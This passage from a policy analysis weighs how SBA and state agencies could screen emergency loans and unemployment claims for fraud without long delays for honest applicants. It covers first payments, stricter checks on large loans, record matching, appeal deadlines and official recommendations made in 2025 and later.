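Better forms would prevent some wrong flags. In *Response to COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape*, DeVries (2023), SBA's acting head of lending, describes applicants who typed a bank's routing number twice and left out the account number, and others who crossed out part of their email address, perhaps to avoid unwanted messages. A website can reject both entries before the applicant submits them.

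SBA could not have reviewed every flagged PPP loan by hand. According to SBA OIG's *SBA's Paycheck Protection Program Loan Review Processes* (2022), the agency resolved about 1.7 million of the 1.96 million flagged 2020 loans without a manual review. It cleared groups of loans that earlier reviews had shown to be low-risk, such as loans of up to $150,000 with few hold codes and none related to fraud. That left about 260,000 files, or 87 days of work. Clearing flags in groups is much faster, but it implies that most of them should not have caused delays.

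The agency also started slowly. Its staff began manual forgiveness reviews in October 2020 and had completed about 28,700 by May 12, 2021, or roughly 130 a day. Contractors reviewed other files, so the total was higher. But if an agency began the next emergency at 130 reviews a day, even the accurate screen's queue would take more than two and a half years to clear, and the delays would cost over $1 billion.

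In late 2021, SBA reported that it had gone from processing close to 2,000 requests for larger EIDL loans a day to more than 37,000. Each loan officer went from 1.86 decisions a day to 15, which implies that the number of officers also roughly doubled, to about 2,500. The agency cleared a backlog of more than 600,000 requests. These applicants already had loans, which made them easier to check than new applicants, and SBA did not report how many of the faster decisions were wrong.

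More reviewers would help a strict screen most. Doubling the pace of review to 6,000 files a day would halve the cost of waiting, saving about $630 million with the 39 percent screen but only $23 million with the more accurate 5 percent screen. Keeping 280 extra reviewers on the payroll at $500 a day would cost about $35 million a year. Over ten years without an emergency, that would total $350 million, far more than they would save with the 5 percent screen. It would be better for the agency to keep a list of trained staff who do other work in normal times and can be called in within days. However, people who rarely review files will make more mistakes, and managers under pressure may set quotas like EIDL's four decisions an hour.

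Before any payment is made, reviewers should start with the least suspicious files, because delaying a thief does no harm that the agency should count. If the scores put every honest applicant first, waiting with the accurate screen would cost $17 million instead of $47 million. No score is that good, but even a rough one would help. Once payments have begun, reviewers should start with the most suspicious files, because the thief receives another payment with each week of delay.

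### A small first payment

An agency could pay everyone a small amount at once and the rest after screening, for example $2,000 immediately and $8,000 later. Thieves whom the screen would have caught would still keep the first payment, which adds $152 million to the losses, but the $2,000 covers 40 days of waiting at $50 a day.

With the 39 percent screen, the first payment prevents about $604 million in harm, four times what it costs. With the 5 percent screen, it prevents at most $47 million, less than it costs. A first payment therefore protects against a long queue, and an agency that expects to clear its flags in a few weeks doesn't need one. It may be worth the cost if nobody knows how accurate the screen will be, which is likely in the first weeks of a new program.

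EIDL advances were a version of this idea. SBA OIG noted that applicants could get one without being approved for a loan, and the program had paid out its $20 billion by July 11, 2020. An agency could avoid two faults in its design. The payment depended on an employee count that nobody checked, and at up to $10,000 it was large enough to be worth stealing on its own.

A flat amount would remove the incentive to invent employees. The agency could also limit the payment to people whose names and Social Security numbers match. The remaining objection is that a first payment attracts applicants who never intend to complete the second stage. If the $2,000 drew in another 100,000 thieves who passed the match with stolen details, the added cost would be $190 million.

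### Stricter checks on larger payments

A fraudulent $1 million loan costs as much as 100 fraudulent $10,000 loans but takes only one review to catch. In PPP, the few loans over $1 million accounted for more than a third of the money.

The case for screening large loans more strictly is weaker if a delay harms borrowers in proportion to the size of their loans. A firm waiting for $1 million may have 60 people to pay. But the evidence that the largest PPP loans saved many jobs is poor, so a delay probably does not harm such a firm 100 times as much as one waiting for $10,000.

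SBA used this approach when it decided whether to forgive PPP loans. It gave sampled loans below $150,000 a light review, sampled loans up to $2 million a fuller one, and larger loans the most thorough. It didn't have enough reviewers for the largest loans. By May 2021 SBA had paid forgiveness on 813 loans of $2 million or more, 799 of them after the 90-day legal deadline. SBA blamed late checklists, late funding for its contractor and competing priorities. From June 2021 it no longer reviewed every large loan. These borrowers already had their money, so the delay mainly left them uncertain about forgiveness. A similar delay before the loans were paid out would have done much more harm.

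Reviewing the largest loans first can save a lot of work. SBA OIG found that SBA had not finished reviewing 37,938 forgiven PPP loans. Of these, 26,234 were for $25,000 or less and totaled $454 million, a tenth of the money. By starting with the other 11,704, reviewers could have covered 90 percent of the money by checking 31 percent of the loans.

The main argument against a threshold is that fraudsters learn where it is. Someone who knows that nobody reads applications under $25,000 can send ten for $24,000 each. The committee's 2023 letter raised a similar worry after an SBA official told the Senate that the agency did not intend to pursue loans under $100,000. An agency can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of small payments and by looking for applications that share a bank account or an address, as ten from one person usually do.

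### Checking continuing claims again

Unemployment benefits go out every week, so a fraudulent claim that an agency missed in April is still costing money in September. GAO concluded from PUA that new controls work less well if states apply them only to new claims. A typical minimum PUA claim paid $775 a week in 2020, so stopping a fraudulent one with 20 weeks left saved $15,500.

A state can avoid most of the harm of a mass freeze like California's by warning people before it stops their payments. Paying for three more weeks while claimants respond would give a thief $2,325, or 15 percent of the $15,500, and honest claimants who replied would miss no payments. A state should also flag no more people each week than its staff can review. At 3,000 reviews a day, the limit would be 21,000 a week, and a list as long as California's 1.1 million would take a year. The state would have to start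 with the most suspicious claims, or use a quick automated identity check for most people and have staff review only those who fail.

For loans, checking tax records later also requires the borrower's permission, which SBA lacked for its early EIDL loans. Adding that permission to every emergency application would cost almost nothing. It would also warn applicants that a check might come later, which may deter some dishonest applicants, but also some honest ones, particularly people who fear the tax authorities for other reasons.

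### Records agreed on in advance

With access to government records, a screen can catch false claims and also clear honest applicants without a person reading the file. If matching records settled half of the wrong flags from the 39 percent screen, the queue would shrink from 144 days to 85, and the cost of waiting would fall by 70 percent, from $1.26 billion to $374 million. Doubling the number of reviewers would reduce the cost by less.

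This is the strongest of the designs, since it reduces both fraud and waiting. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, a research group, argues that agencies need not trade fast payment for protection against fraud if they put the tools in place beforehand. The arithmetic supports that up to a point. Better records reduce both fraud and waiting, but once an emergency begins, an agency has to work with the records and staff it has, and a stricter rule will again mean longer waits.

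The main objection to a permanent link to payroll or tax data is privacy, since the link can be misused in normal times, when nobody needs relief quickly. Yes-or-no answers would limit what the paying agency learns, and Congress could allow large-scale checks only during a declared emergency. The link would still need testing every year so that agencies find its faults before a crisis. Payroll and tax records also do little to verify new businesses and freelancers, who would make up much of the remaining queue.

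### Appeals and deadlines

EIDL applicants whom SBA turned down had six months to ask for reconsideration, and 30 days to appeal if SBA refused again. SBA's 2021 guidance set no deadline for the agency to answer, and promised a review only while money remained. A business with a good case could therefore win after the money had run out. Setting aside funds for appeals would fix this cheaply. In the model, paying all 4,500 wrongly refused applicants would cost $45 million, less than half a percent of the program.

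People also need to know how to resolve a flag. In an informal 2021 poll of PPP lenders, reported in the Coleman Report's *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*, 72 percent did not know how to resolve a hold code, and only 29 percent had cleared one that was blocking a second loan. The respondents came from the audience of a trade newsletter's daily show, so they may have had more problems than other lenders, but they were probably also better informed than most borrowers.

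A deadline for the agency is harder to design. The 90-day limit on PPP forgiveness had little force, and SBA missed it for about 107,000 loans worth $66.4 billion. One way to enforce a deadline is to pay automatically when it passes. In the model, an agency that had to pay every unresolved file after 21 days would release about 62,000 of the 125,000 flagged payments without review. It would lose $377 million to fraud and save honest applicants only about $12 million in waiting costs.

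Automatic payment would work only if reviewers could meet the deadline, which here would take about 6,000 reviews a day, twice SBA's pace. If they can't, a missed deadline should trigger a partial payment or move the file to a senior reviewer. Applicants also cause some of the delay. Rivera, an SBA official, told the Senate in 2021 that EIDL applications had taken just under 17 days on average since June 2020, and that eight of those days were due to applicants being slow to choose an amount or sign documents. An agency should exclude the time it spends waiting for a reply from the deadline, but only if it has asked a clear question.

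### What official bodies have proposed

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Blueprint for Enhanced Program Integrity* (2025) compiles recommendations from several years of audits. It advises agencies to train staff for a crisis, replace old computer systems and assess the fraud risk of every new program. It also advises them to gather Social Security numbers, dates of birth and internet addresses, which PPP did not fully collect. It recommends that agency officials, the White House budget office and the inspector general meet while designing a program, before any money goes out.

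A meeting of that kind would take a few days and might have caught faults like EIDL's failure to check changes of bank account. But most of the advice is about general readiness and does not specify how many honest applicants an agency may delay, or for how long. The chapter for legislators recommends removing barriers to data access and giving inspectors general more powers, according to MeriTalk's *PRAC Offers Policy Recs for Fraud Prevention*.

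In 2025, GAO made a narrower recommendation, that SBA and its inspector general agree on a plan for referring suspected EIDL fraud. SBA accepted. The plan would help investigators after the money has been paid out, but it would not shorten any applicant's wait.

Of the five recommendations SBA made in 2023, the most useful, besides access to payroll and tax records, is a permanent legal framework for emergency business loans. Congress could write it in advance and fund it only when needed. SBA would then have its rules, software and staff plans ready instead of having to build a program in a week. The drawbacks are that fraudsters could study the rules for years, and that a program designed for a pandemic might work badly in a banking crisis or after a cyberattack.

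SBA also asked Congress for more money to run the programs. Its administrative funding was less than 0.2 percent of PPP's cost, while its ordinary programs typically receive 10 to 15 percent of theirs. Ten percent of PPP would have been $79 billion, more than an emergency program could spend well at short notice. But in the model's $10 billion program, 1 percent would be $100 million, enough to read each of the 431,000 flagged files about seven times.

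Another SBA proposal would make lenders share responsibility for fraud by removing or rewriting the promise not to hold them liable for borrowers' false statements. This would give thousands of lenders an immediate reason to review applications and would discourage firms like Blueacorn from approving them indiscriminately. It could also slow payment and lead banks to favor existing customers, which is how many of the smallest and Black-owned firms missed out in 2020. Congress could limit the harm by making lenders liable only if they skipped specified checks.

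*Recommendations for Congressional Action* includes requiring agencies and states to use Do Not Pay, using emergency funding laws to suspend hiring and purchasing rules, and letting the Treasury claw back electronic payments (IBM Center for The Business of Government). Faster hiring would shorten the queue. Clawing back payments would help only if the agency spotted the fraud before the thief moved the money.

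### What has changed since 2025

Congress has made the Treasury's access to death records permanent and has also extended the oversight committee, which would otherwise have closed. According to Dieffenbach, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 keeps the committee open until September 2034 and gives it $88 million. The committee spends about $18.5 million a year, so at that rate the money would last less than five of the nine years.

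The administration has concentrated on loans that SBA has already paid. On her first day as SBA administrator in 2025, Kelly Loeffler announced a "zero-tolerance policy" for fraud, a working group and a "Fraud Czar" (Coleman 2025, *SBA and COVID-19 Loan Fraud*). The suspensions and the referral of 562,000 loans to the Treasury followed in 2026. Taken literally, zero tolerance would mean flagging nearly everyone, which is the most expensive policy in the model if it applies before payment.

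GAO estimates that the controls SBA added to its pandemic programs had saved more than $30 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to NTD's *SBA Refers 562,000 Suspected Fraudulent Loans Worth $22.2 Billion to Treasury*. Like similar totals, this one does not include what honest applicants lost by waiting.

None of these measures creates a standing loan program, a reserve of reviewers or a right for SBA to check applicants' details with Social Security. Those three take the longest to arrange of the designs above, and an agency could not set them up in the week SBA had in 2020.
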